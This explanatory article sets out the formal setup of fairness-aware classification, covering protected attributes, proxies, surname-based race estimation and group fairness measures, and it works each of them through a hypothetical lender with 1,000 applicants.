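# The formal setup of fairness-aware supervised learning: protected attributes, subgroups and group discrimination measures

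## What does fairness add to a supervised learning problem?

Fairness-aware supervised learning is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers applied to people. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, and here the categories determine who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or release before trial. Besides ordinary information like income or education, the data often include characteristics such as sex, race or age that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. Researchers want classifiers that make few mistakes and do not serve one group much worse than another. Much of the field's basic vocabulary comes from attempts to define "not much worse" as precisely as mathematics has long defined "few mistakes".

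### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning needs past cases with known answers. For a lender, these are past customers. Each customer's record holds features (income, debts, years in the present job) and a true label, which is whether the customer repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a classifier f, which takes a new applicant's features and returns a predicted label. The true label, also called the ground truth, is usually written y, and the prediction is written ŷ. Both take one of two values, + or −. The + label is the positive class, meaning the label of interest. It is usually the outcome people hope for, such as "will repay", but in criminal justice it tends to be "will reoffend".

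A lender can learn about new customers from old ones only if the two groups have something in common, and the theory assumes that they do. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan represent a population as a probability distribution. This works like a fixed table with one row for each possible combination of features and label, and a weight on each row. Sampling a person means picking a row at random in proportion to its weight. Each pick is independent of the others and leaves the table unchanged. If past and future applicants both come from this table, a pattern that holds among enough past borrowers should roughly hold among future ones.

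The standard goal is then a low average error, the probability that the prediction differs from the truth:

err(f) = P(ŷ ≠ y)

A lender may prefer to assign a separate cost to each of the two possible mistakes, making a bad loan and turning away a good customer, and minimise the average cost. When the costs are equal, the best rule accepts everyone whose probability of repaying, given their features, exceeds one half. When bad loans cost more, the threshold is higher. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the algorithm estimates a score from the data and the lender applies a threshold to it.

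Average error can be a crude measure even when fairness is not a concern. *Classification* points out that a rule that always predicts "no fatal accident next year" is right about nearly every driver but has no value for assessing risk.

### Splitting the features

*Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) describes what it calls the typical fairness-aware setup, which divides the features into non-protected attributes U, such as education or income, and protected attributes S, such as race, gender or religion. Each record is a triple (u, s, y) of one person's values, and a dataset of n people is n independent draws from the joint distribution P(U × S × Y). If the lender records both sex and age group as protected, s has two entries, for example "woman, older".

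P is a joint distribution over u, s and y, so it determines how education relates to sex and how repayment relates to each of them. Any population inequality recorded in the data is therefore in P before anyone trains a classifier.

Notation varies between papers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses (X, A, Y), where A is the protected attribute. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) also uses a and x, and adds d for the decision, because a loan officer, for example, may not simply follow the prediction.

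Splitting the features does not by itself change what the algorithm learns. A lender could put u and s back together, train on everything and get the classifier it would have got anyway. It could also withhold s from the classifier, which gives an attribute-blind rule f(u) in place of the attribute-aware f(u, s). Either way, anyone checking the result needs s, because s is what allows them to sort the people by group and look at each group's results separately. The average error hides these, being a weighted mean of the groups' errors:

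err(f) = Σ P(s) · P(ŷ ≠ y | s), summed over the groups s

Average error gives little weight to a small group. Suppose one applicant in ten belongs to a minority on which the classifier does no better than a coin toss, while it errs on 10% of everyone else. The average error is still only 14%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a credit model can raise overall profit while turning down creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data carry the traces of redlining, the old practice of marking off minority neighbourhoods on a map.

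Training for accuracy can also widen an existing gap. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes a result on census records used to predict whether a person's income is high or low. In the data, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. The predictions of a trained naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic method) had a gap of 0.34. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase to the tendency of learning algorithms to favor simple, general patterns. High-earning women were the rarest combination in the data, and algorithms tend to drop rare patterns.

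### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants and records two protected attributes, sex and age. Each attribute has two values, which gives four subgroups. The positive class is "creditworthy", and the lender accepts exactly the applicants its classifier predicts to be creditworthy.

| Subgroup | People | Creditworthy | Creditworthy and accepted | Not creditworthy but accepted |
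|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 200 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Older women | 200 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Younger men | 300 | 150 | 130 | 30 |
| Older men | 300 | 150 | 110 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 320 | 120 |

To keep sampling noise out of the way, treat these 1,000 people as the entire population, so that shares are probabilities.

The classifier refuses 80 of the 400 creditworthy applicants and accepts 120 of the 600 others, which makes 200 mistakes, an error of 20%. Refusing everyone would give an error of 40%. The error is also 20% for each sex, with 120 mistakes among 600 men and 80 among 400 women. But half of the mistakes about men are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with a quarter (20 of 80) for women. This matters because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A wrongly refused applicant goes without the loan, while a wrongly accepted one costs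 the lender money and, as Mitchell and colleagues note, may end up with a damaged credit score.

To keep the two mistakes apart, people in the field cross the truth with the prediction in a two-by-two table, often called a confusion matrix. For the men, adding the two age groups together, it looks like this:

| Men | Creditworthy (y = +) | Not creditworthy (y = −) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (ŷ = +) | 240 true positives | 60 false positives | 300 |
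| Refused (ŷ = −) | 60 false negatives | 240 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 600 |

This table gives five rates. Each is a share of some set of men, and they differ mostly in which men are in the denominator.

| Rate | Share of whom, and doing what | As a probability | For men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | All men who are creditworthy | P(y = + \| men) | 300/600 = 50% |
| Selection rate | All men whom the lender accepts | P(ŷ = + \| men) | 300/600 = 50% |
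| True positive rate | Creditworthy men whom the lender accepts | P(ŷ = + \| y = +, men) | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Men who are not creditworthy whom the lender accepts | P(ŷ = + \| y = −, men) | 60/300 = 20% |
| Precision | Accepted men who are creditworthy | P(y = + \| ŷ = +, men) | 240/300 = 80% |

The base rate describes the men and would be the same under any classifier. The other four depend on the classifier as well.

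The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse here because both are 240/300 for the men. The true positive rate divides by the 300 creditworthy men, and precision divides by the 300 accepted men. The two are equal only because the lender happens to accept as many men as are creditworthy. Mitchell and colleagues associate the true positive rate with the applicant's point of view and precision with the lender's. An applicant who would repay cares about the chance that someone like him gets the loan. The lender knows only its own predictions when it decides, so it cares about how often a favourable one turns out right.

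Some other rates are 100% minus one of these five. For example, the false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses, which is 20% for men. It equals 100% minus the true positive rate, so two groups with the same true positive rate also have the same false negative rate. The negative predictive value, the share of refused applicants who are not creditworthy, is not 100% minus any of the five. For men, it is 240/300, or 80%, from the "Refused" row of their table.

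Once the classifier has made its predictions, all five rates can be computed without u (income and education), using only the number of people with each combination of group, truth and prediction. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on these counts. There are eight counts for two groups and sixteen for the lender's four subgroups, which the applicant table lists four to a row. This helps outside auditors, who may not have access to a company's features or model. But two classifiers with the same counts look equally fair by these criteria, however differently they arrived at their predictions.

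### Where the formulation came from

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the practice of comparing rates like these between groups to educational and employment testing in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A test resembles a classifier, with questions in place of features. In 1973 the testing researcher Nancy Cole defined fairness as an equal true positive rate in every subgroup, a criterion that machine learning researchers rediscovered more than forty years later. The testing field had largely given up on such definitions by the end of the 1970s because it had found several competing ones and no clear grounds for choosing among them.

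Computer scientists took up the problem through data mining, the automated search for patterns in databases. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied decision rules extracted from databases and used for tasks such as credit approval. These rules can be discriminatory in the sense of civil rights law, and removing the discriminatory attributes from the data is not enough to prevent this when other background knowledge is available. They tested their method on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 records of bank account holders, according to MPI-SWS's lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery*. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), the same researchers defined their measures as functions of a contingency table similar to the two-by-two table above.

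In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer took the next step, trying to build a classifier that avoids the problem. They modified naive Bayes so that its predictions would be independent of a sensitive attribute. This work won them the prize announced in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, then fully stated what they called the discrimination-aware classification problem. The input is a labelled dataset with one or more sensitive attributes, and the output is a classifier whose predictions should not correlate with those attributes. The classifier is judged on both accuracy and discrimination. This is already the (u, s, y) setup in different notation. "Fairness" became the preferred word around the same time. Kamishima and colleagues chose it partly because "discrimination"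 in data mining often means classification.

Between 2012 and 2017, the main question became what should be equal. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; conference version 2012) formulated fair classification as minimising expected loss subject to a fairness constraint. The constraint compares individuals and requires that similar people get similar treatment. Hardt and colleagues compared groups instead, but only among people with the same true label. In 2016, the two sides of a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use for defendants, relied on different criteria. Researchers soon proved that some of these criteria cannot hold together except in special cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) retells this history and proves a new result of the same kind, still starting from features, an outcome and a group.

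### What the formulation takes for granted

The setup assumes that the distribution P stays fixed, so that next year's applicants resemble last year's, and that predictions do not influence outcomes. *Classification* describes a case where the second assumption fails. A school predicts that a student will drop out and steps in to help, which makes dropping out less likely. Evaluating each person separately also assumes that a decision about one person does not affect another, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing a loan to one family member may change whether another can repay.

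The label and the decision each have two values, so the formulation reduces a real lender's choice of amount, interest rate and term to yes or no. Researchers often simplify the protected attribute in the same way. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, restrict their review to one binary attribute for clarity and remark that most of the definitions extend naturally. By contrast, Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, argue that reducing an attribute with many values to two can misjudge how much discrimination there is. Of the 20 fairness measures they tabulate, 17 have definitions that suit only binary labels and 14 cover only a single protected attribute.

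The formulation assumes that the ground-truth labels are correct. The applicant table counts the creditworthy people among the 560 applicants the lender refused, but no actual lender would know this number, because lenders only learn whether people repay if they give them a loan. Even where labels exist, the formulation has to assume that they are equally accurate across groups.

Finally, every record has a correct value of S. The lender's table lists each of the 1,000 applicants as a man or a woman and as younger or older. Before anyone could count the groups, someone had to choose these characteristics to protect, treat sex as having two values, and set the age that separates younger from older applicants.

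## What is a protected attribute, and how does it enter the data?

Someone, usually a legislature, decides which attributes are protected, such as sex and age for the lender with 1,000 applicants. A learning algorithm handles a column for sex in the same way as a column for shoe size, and no calculation on the records could reveal that only one of them matters for fairness.

### The legal lists

EU anti-discrimination law on employment and everyday contracts uses a closed list of grounds, meaning that courts do not add to it. Roy and colleagues give the grounds as racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age, and sexual orientation. In the 2014 *Kaltoft* case, a Danish childminder argued that his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The European Court of Justice held that EU law has no separate ground of obesity, although obesity can amount to a disability if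 it limits someone's working life over a long period. Four directives set out the grounds, and each covers different parts of life. For example, one covers employment and occupation, and another covers equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. The grounds that apply therefore depend on the decision the classifier makes.

The United States has several lists of protected attributes, even within lending. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) lists the protected classes under two federal statutes as they then stood. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act both cover race, color, national origin, religion and sex. The credit statute adds age, marital status, receipt of public assistance, and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law. The housing statute adds disability, familial status and gender identity. Receipt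 of public assistance belongs in S under the credit statute, but it describes where someone's money comes from, and a European lender would probably put it with income among the non-protected attributes U.

Roy and colleagues warn that legal grounds and table columns do not map one to one. A column for body weight, for example, would bear on disability in some cases of obesity but not in others. In their example of a minimum height for security jobs, average height varies with nationality, which is not on the EU list, but nationality correlates with ethnic origin, which is on it. They use "sex" for the biological property that affects height and "gender" for the social roles that affect who wears a headscarf, but a dataset typically has one column for both.

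### Turning a person into a value

Someone has to decide what values a protected attribute can take, and researchers often choose two. Roy and colleagues define each protected attribute as binary, with a group g and its complement ḡ (everyone else). A binary age attribute requires a cut-off.

Suppose the lender's cut-off between younger and older is 40. It then accepts 220 of 500 younger applicants and 220 of 500 older ones, a selection rate of 44% for both, and age appears to make no difference. Now suppose that the lender also has exact ages, and that they break down like this:

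| Age | People | Accepted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| 30 to 39 | 250 | 140 | 56% |
| 40 to 59 | 300 | 160 | 53% |
| 60 and over | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The classifier is hard on people at both ends. Whether a two-value column shows this depends on where the line falls:

| Cut-off | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80/250 = 32% | 360/750 = 48% | 16 points, against the younger |
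| 40 | 220/500 = 44% | 220/500 = 44% | None |
| 60 | 380/800 = 47.5% | 60/200 = 30% | 17.5 points, against the older |

Every row has the same applicants and decisions. An auditor who picks the age cut-off after seeing the results could report discrimination against the young, against the old, or none, so it is worth fixing the cut-off in advance and also keeping the finer age bands.

Race raises the same difficulty, but its categories have no obvious order. If a lender accepts 44% of white applicants, 60% of one minority group and 28% of another of equal size, then a column that records only "white" and "non-white" gives both categories an acceptance rate of 44% and hides the difference between the two minority groups.

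Keeping more than two categories still requires choosing which ones. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, describe the six that a common American method uses: Hispanic, and then non-Hispanic White, Black, Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The categories are mutually exclusive, so a person who is both Black and Hispanic counts only as Hispanic. They are also broad, so Korean Americans and Samoans share one. Wastvedt and colleagues treat self-reported race and ethnicity as the gold standard, but many health records don't meet it because the form offered too few options or a third party supplied the answer. Even when people are asked directly, many leave the question blank, often not at random.

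Analysts often also name one group as privileged. Chen and colleagues call the advantaged group a and the disadvantaged group b, and subtract b's rate of favourable outcomes from a's, so a positive gap means b does worse. For the lender's applicants, with men as a, the gap is 50% − 35% = 15 points. The labels are easy to assign for sex here, but for age they are a guess, and the right guess changes with the cut-off. *The Fairness Field Guide* replaces "protected attribute" with "marginalisation attribute", whose values are marginalised and non-marginalised. Coding S this way requires a judgment about which group society marginalises, made before anyone examines a classifier.

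Finally, each record has one value of S, with no date attached. This treats the attribute as fixed, which is roughly right for ethnic origin over the life of a loan, less so for religion or for disability, which people acquire and sometimes lose, and wrong for age. An applicant who was 39 when the lender refused her may be 40 when an auditor opens the file.

### Why deleting the column does not remove its influence

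A lender might try to avoid the problem by dropping the protected attribute S from its data. *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2025) describes this as the naive first approach to fairness, usually known as "fairness through unawareness". It fails because a model can predict S from other columns related to it, which are called proxies.

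Suppose that 240 of the lender's 400 women and 60 of its 600 men have had a career break of more than a year. A rule that refuses everyone with such a break does not use sex, but it refuses 60% of the women and 10% of the men. Whether someone has had a break is also a good clue to their sex, since 240 of the 300 people with a break, or 80%, are women.

Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Before the lender knows anything else about an applicant, the odds that she is a woman are 400 to 600, or 2 to 3. A career break is six times as common among women as among men, so it raises the odds to 4 to 1, the same 80% as before. Suppose that part-time work is five times as common among women, and unrelated to career breaks among people of the same sex. The odds that an applicant with both is a woman are then 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the data has a few dozen columns like these, deleting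 the "sex" column removes very little information.

A training algorithm that minimises average error will tend to use this information, even if no one at the lender intends it to. In the applicant table, half of the men but only a quarter of the women are creditworthy. Unless the other features fully account for that difference, sex helps to predict repayment, and so does any feature that stands in for sex.

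Data can encode membership in a protected group without a column for it. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding and list it among the discriminatory practices that a definition of fairness should rule out. Their running example comes from a 2010 newspaper report about an advertising network that tracked what people browsed and bought. The network sorted each person into one of 66 market segments, with names like "White Picket Fences", and a credit card company used the segment to choose which card to offer. A segment built from income, age, children and education can contain a good deal of information about race.

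Roy and colleagues distinguish the legal categories of direct discrimination, which is discriminatory treatment on a protected ground, and indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The career-break rule is plausibly indirect discrimination. Removing the proxies for sex along with the sex column is rarely practical, because income and education are related to both sex and repayment, and a lender that removed every column related to sex would have little left to predict with.

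### Checking a classifier that never sees S

Checking the career-break rule still requires S, as with any attribute-blind classifier, because without a record of sex nobody could see that the rule refuses 60% of the women and 10% of the men. Using S to check predictions does not require using it to make them, so a lender can keep S in a separate file that is available to auditors but is never an input to the classifier.

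Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that US creditors may not discriminate by race but, outside mortgages, generally may not collect applicants' race either. For mortgages, another statute requires lenders to collect and report it. Chen and colleagues add that lenders may invite applicants to identify their race voluntarily, but only for compliance purposes. Regulators and lenders checking for discrimination in car loans and credit cards have therefore mostly had to guess applicants' race.

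### Guessing a missing attribute

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, and it combines clues as the career-break example did. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, taken from the census. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

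P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) · P(area | race) / Σ P(race′ | surname) · P(area | race′), summed over all groups race′

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 70% to group B, and the applicant's area is home to 2% of all members of A and 0.5% of all members of B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.006 for A and 0.0035 for B, so the applicant belongs to A with probability 0.006/0.0095, or 63%. This calculation assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives with the same surname often live near one another, which violates the assumption.

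In 2013 the US consumer finance regulator relied on guesses from BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank. Chen and colleagues say these guesses supported a $98 million fine. Critics argued that the method exaggerated the disparity.

Errors in guessing applicants' sex can widen or narrow the measured gap. Errors unrelated to the lender's decisions narrow it. Suppose an auditor correctly guesses the sex of 90% of the men and 90% of the women, regardless of who got a loan. The 580 guessed men are 540 men and 40 women, and their selection rate is 49%. The 420 guessed women include 60 men, and their rate is 37%. The measured gap is 12 points, while the true gap is 15. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this for regressions, the statistical models that auditors fit to such data. The estimate for each guessed group is a weighted mixture of the true groups' values, and under certain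 conditions the mixing must shrink the differences.

The errors in BISG are related to the decisions because where people live is related to how much they earn. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented example. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group a and 30 from group b. A low-income neighbourhood has 30 people from a and 70 from b. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The true approval rates are 70% for a and 30% for b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% for a and 0% for b, a gap of 100 points.

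In their other case the lender favors group b within each neighbourhood, approving 80% of b and 70% of a in the rich one, and 30% of b and 20% of a in the poor one. Group b still does worse overall because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor's method gives 46.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. When income alone decides, this weighted method recovers the true gap of 40 points. Given enough data, it is exact whenever race makes no further difference to the decision among people with the same name and address. When the lender favors b within neighbourhoods, this assumption fails, and the weighted gap is 18 points instead of 10. On public mortgage application data that recorded race, assigning people to single groups mostly overstated the gap,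 by an amount that varied strongly with the probability threshold, while the weighted method tended to understate it.

A cleverer estimator cannot solve the problem in general. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy information alone usually cannot identify the disparity. In the invented case with the favored group b, the auditor sees that the lender approved 73 of 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 of 100 in the poor one, and knows the racial mix of each, but not who was approved. If as many of the approved people as possible were members of a, then a is ahead by 94 points. If as many as possible were members of b, then b is ahead by 14. Any gap between these extremes also fits the data, so an honest result would be a range, which may be too wide to be useful without further assumptions.

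Rates that depend on the true label are even harder to estimate without a record of race. Wastvedt and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated false negative rate depends on how wrong the group probabilities are, on average, among the creditworthy people the classifier refused and among those it accepted. Because the auditor cannot observe either number, they suggest trying a plausible range for both and reporting the resulting range of rates, as they do for an algorithm that informs osteoporosis treatment.

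Better guesses of race would reduce the problem, though recent progress is modest. *ℓBISG* (2026) presents a version of the standard method that works from lists of names for each group. On voter files from Florida and North Carolina, it is about as accurate as the standard method, and adding first names improves it. But high accuracy is not enough to ensure that disparities are measured correctly. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to car insurance premiums in their postal areas. Errors in guessed race varied with the area's racial mix and wealth, and they remained related to price after statistical controls. The measured disparity could therefore be smaller or larger with guessed race than with self-reported race.

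### What EU law allows in 2026

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as data about a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophy, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so the lender's two columns fall under the ordinary data protection rules. A lender that wanted to check its classifier for discrimination by ethnic origin or disability would need an exception.

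A broader exception has existed since July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act and deleted Article 10(5), which had given a similar permission only to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them. Under Article 4a, these providers may still "exceptionally" process special categories to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission now also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly covered organisations may use it only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

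The same conditions apply to every organisation. It may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must limit re-use of the data, apply state-of-the-art security such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and prevent other parties from accessing the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and record why the processing was strictly necessary. The article allows the newly included organisations to run such checks but does not require them to.

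An organisation that wants to ask people for their ethnic origin legally has to explain why less sensitive data would not be enough. Evidence that guessing the attribute instead can turn a gap of 10 points into one of 46 could help with that explanation, though a regulator might not accept it.

### Can a column hold race?

Roy and colleagues remark that everyone has a gender, an ethnic origin and an age, and that others categorise people by these concepts. One objection to the whole setup starts from this categorising by others. A record (u, s, y) represents race as a stable feature of a person, like height, alongside education and income. But the racial categories a person falls under depend on the country, the period and the observer. If race is a way in which a society sorts people, then it consists largely of the results of that sorting: where people live, which schools admitted them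 and what work employers offered them. The formulation puts those things in U, so comparing two applicants "with the same education, income and address but of different race" leaves out most of what race has meant in their lives.

The reply is that nobody can detect a disadvantage without some way of saying who suffers it. A category can be useful for counting without marking a natural kind. If landlords and banks sort people by race, a column that records roughly the same sorting will show the results. On this view, the purpose justifies the category and determines which version to use. Self-reported identity is probably right for finding out whether a community has poorer access to credit. For finding out whether loan officers treat people differently by appearance, the relevant fact is how applicants look to them, so self-report may be the wrong column even though it is the gold standard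 for identity. Xin and colleagues cite a study of loan approvals that took its benchmark for race from images.

The reply seems to justify counting, but it gives less support to the stronger claims that people attach to the counts. A 15-point gap in selection rate between two groups is a fact about how a classifier's decisions are distributed across a given grouping of people. To say that race or sex caused the gap, with everything else held equal, one has to specify what "everything else" leaves out, and the split between U and S is not enough to determine that.

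## How is a difference between two groups measured?

Besides the 15-point gap in selection rate between men and women, an auditor can use the lender's applicant table to compare how often creditworthy applicants of each sex get a loan, how often accepted applicants of each sex repay, or how often the classifier is wrong about each sex. Most well-known group definitions of fairness use the same formula with different entries. Whichever definition she picks, she also has to decide whom to compare women with, whether to subtract or divide the rates, and how large a gap to accept.

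### An event and a condition

Roy and colleagues write the discrimination of a classifier with respect to one protected attribute as

F = P(ŷ | g, C) − P(ŷ | ḡ, C) − ε

where g is a group and ḡ its complement, ε is the gap people are willing to tolerate, and C stands for extra conditions.

This version is flawed because it uses C for two purposes. For statistical parity, Roy and colleagues set C to ŷ = +, the outcome they want to count. For equal opportunity, they set it to "ŷ = y, given y = +", which combines the outcome they want to count (a correct prediction) with a restriction on whom to count it among (people whose true label is positive). Substituting the first of these for C in the formula gives P(ŷ = + | g, ŷ = +). If g is women, this is the share of accepted women whom the lender accepts, and it is 100% for every group and every classifier. The flaw is only in the notation, because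 Roy and colleagues write out both examples in full and their meaning is clear there.

Subtracting ε also limits the difference in only one direction. If g is women, the difference in selection rate is −15 points, and F is negative for any tolerance. If g is men, the difference is +15 points, and F is positive for any tolerance below 15. With such a tolerance, the same lender would pass or fail depending on which sex the auditor called g.

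A cleaner version keeps the two jobs apart. Choose an event E and a condition C, and compute

D = P(E | g, C) − P(E | ḡ, C)

Under this choice of E and C, the classifier is fair if |D| ≤ ε. The denominator counts the people who meet condition C, and the numerator counts those among them for whom event E occurs. Below, g is women, so a negative D means that the event is rarer among women than among men.

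### The definitions, one by one

The lender has 400 female applicants. It accepts 80 of the 100 who are creditworthy and 60 of the 300 who are not. The men's figures are in their confusion matrix. One of the definitions also needs a non-protected attribute, for which this example uses income. The lender accepts 90 of the 150 women and 270 of the 450 men with a higher income, and 50 of the 250 women and 30 of the 150 men with a lower income.

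| Definition | Event E | Condition C | Women | Men | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | ŷ = + | None | 140/400 = 35% | 300/600 = 50% | −15 |
| Equal opportunity | ŷ = + | y = + | 80/100 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | 0 |
| Equalised odds | ŷ = + | y = +, then y = − | 80%, then 60/300 = 20% | 80%, then 60/300 = 20% | 0, then 0 |
| Conditional statistical parity | ŷ = + | Higher income, then lower income | 90/150 = 60%, then 50/250 = 20% | 270/450 = 60%, then 30/150 = 20% | 0, then 0 |
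| Predictive parity | y = + | ŷ = + | 80/140 = 57.1% | 240/300 = 80% | −22.9 |

The lender meets three of these definitions exactly and fails the other two by wide margins, mainly because the base rate is 25% for women and 50% for men.

**Statistical parity** compares only selection rates. An auditor can compute it without true labels, which a real lender lacks for the people it refused. However, it reflects only how many women get loans, not which women. The lender could reduce the gap to zero by accepting 60 more women, drawn at random from the 260 it now refuses. Only 20 of those 260 are creditworthy, so most of the 60 would probably default.

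**Equal opportunity** requires that sex make no difference to the chance of getting the loan among people who would repay. It does not cover people who would not repay, and it relies entirely on the ground truth.

**Equalised odds** adds the same comparison among people who would not repay, so it produces two values of D, and both have to be within the tolerance. Some software reports their average instead, which can hide large differences. If women's true positive rate were 20 points below men's and their false positive rate 20 points above, the average would be zero, even though the classifier would be much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones among women than among men.

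**Predictive parity** starts from the lender's decisions rather than the true labels. The auditor takes the people the lender accepted in each group and measures what share of them are creditworthy. This is the only definition in the table that uses true labels but needs none for refused applicants, so a lender can compute it from its own records. It is undefined for a group in which the lender accepts nobody.

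The meaning of D's sign depends on the measure. Women's selection rate is 15 points lower, which counts against them. Their precision is 22.9 points lower, which means that accepted women repay less often than accepted men and suggests that the lender set a lower bar for women. Economists have used this comparison as an "outcome test" for discrimination. If the accepted members of one group repay more often than other accepted applicants, the lender probably demanded more of them. By that reasoning, the same classifier seems to disadvantage women when judged by selection rate and men when judged by precision. The outcome test can mislead, though, because it averages over everyone accepted, while the bar concerns only borderline cases. Men and women could face the same bar and still differ in precision if more of the men clear it by a wide margin.

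### When a factor counts as legitimate

Conditional statistical parity compares people who share the same value of a factor that the auditor considers a legitimate reason for the decision. The lender accepts men and women at the same rate at either income level, and women do worse overall only because fewer of them have a higher income.

Whether this clears the lender depends on one's view of income. Someone who thinks a lender may fairly prefer people who earn more will say that the 15 points come from the labor market, not from the lender. Someone else will answer that employers underpay women, and that conditioning on income removes this disadvantage from the measurement even though women still face it. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, so the auditor takes a side when she chooses C.

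Arithmetic gives another reason to be wary of conditional statistical parity, because a rule that uses only one factor always passes when that factor is the condition. The career-break rule refuses women six times as often as men, yet it satisfies the definition given career breaks, because it rejects everyone with a break and accepts everyone without one. The definition is therefore useful only if the auditor has reasons for her list of legitimate factors that don't come from the classifier she is checking. A longer list also leaves fewer people in each comparison, until she is comparing, for example, one woman with two men.

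### Names that do not match

Most of these definitions have several names in the literature, and occasionally two definitions share a name. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) lists 20 definitions with their aliases. Statistical parity is also called "group fairness", "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking". Equalised odds is also called "disparate mistreatment" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality". Equal false positive rates alone are called "false positive error rate balance" or "predictive equality", which is easy to confuse with predictive parity.

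The most confusing term is "equal opportunity". Hardt, Price and Srebro use it to mean equal true positive rates, as does this text. Michael Kearns and colleagues, whose 2018 work on subgroups later researchers often build on, use it to mean equal false positive rates. The two usages are closer than they look, because both can mean treating the people who deserve the good outcome equally across groups. When the positive class is "will repay", those people are the positives, so equal treatment means equal true positive rates. When it is "will reoffend", they are the negatives, so it means equal false positive rates. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking both the formula and which label is the favourable one.

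Other choices of E and the condition give further definitions. With E as "the prediction is correct" and no condition, D compares accuracy, which Verma and Rubin list as overall accuracy equality. The lender satisfies this, with 80% accuracy for each sex. One can also extend predictive parity by comparing how often the prediction is correct among refused people. Of the 260 women the lender refuses, 240 (92.3%) are not creditworthy, compared with 80% of refused men, so D is +12.3 points.

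Some definitions do not fit any choice of E and C. Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which is 20 to 60 for women and 60 to 60 for men, and this ratio is not a share of any set of people. Definitions based on scores need an average in place of a probability, for example the average score of creditworthy women against that of creditworthy men. Group counts are not enough for definitions that compare individuals, such as the one by Dwork and colleagues, or for definitions that depend on what caused a decision.

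### Compared with whom?

An auditor could also compare women with all applicants rather than with men, which changes the second term of the formula from P(E | ḡ, C) to P(E | C). The lender accepts 440 of 1,000 applicants, or 44%, so the rate for women is 9 percentage points below the overall rate and the rate for men is 6 points above it.

The two kinds of gap are related in a simple way when there is no condition:

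P(E | g) − P(E) = (1 − share of g) × [P(E | g) − P(E | ḡ)]

For women this is 0.6 × (−15) = −9. The gap with everyone is always smaller than the gap with the rest, because "everyone" includes the group itself, and the larger the group, the more the gap shrinks. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants and the lender accepts its members 15 points less often than the rest, the minority is 13.5 points below the overall rate and the majority is 1.5 points above it.

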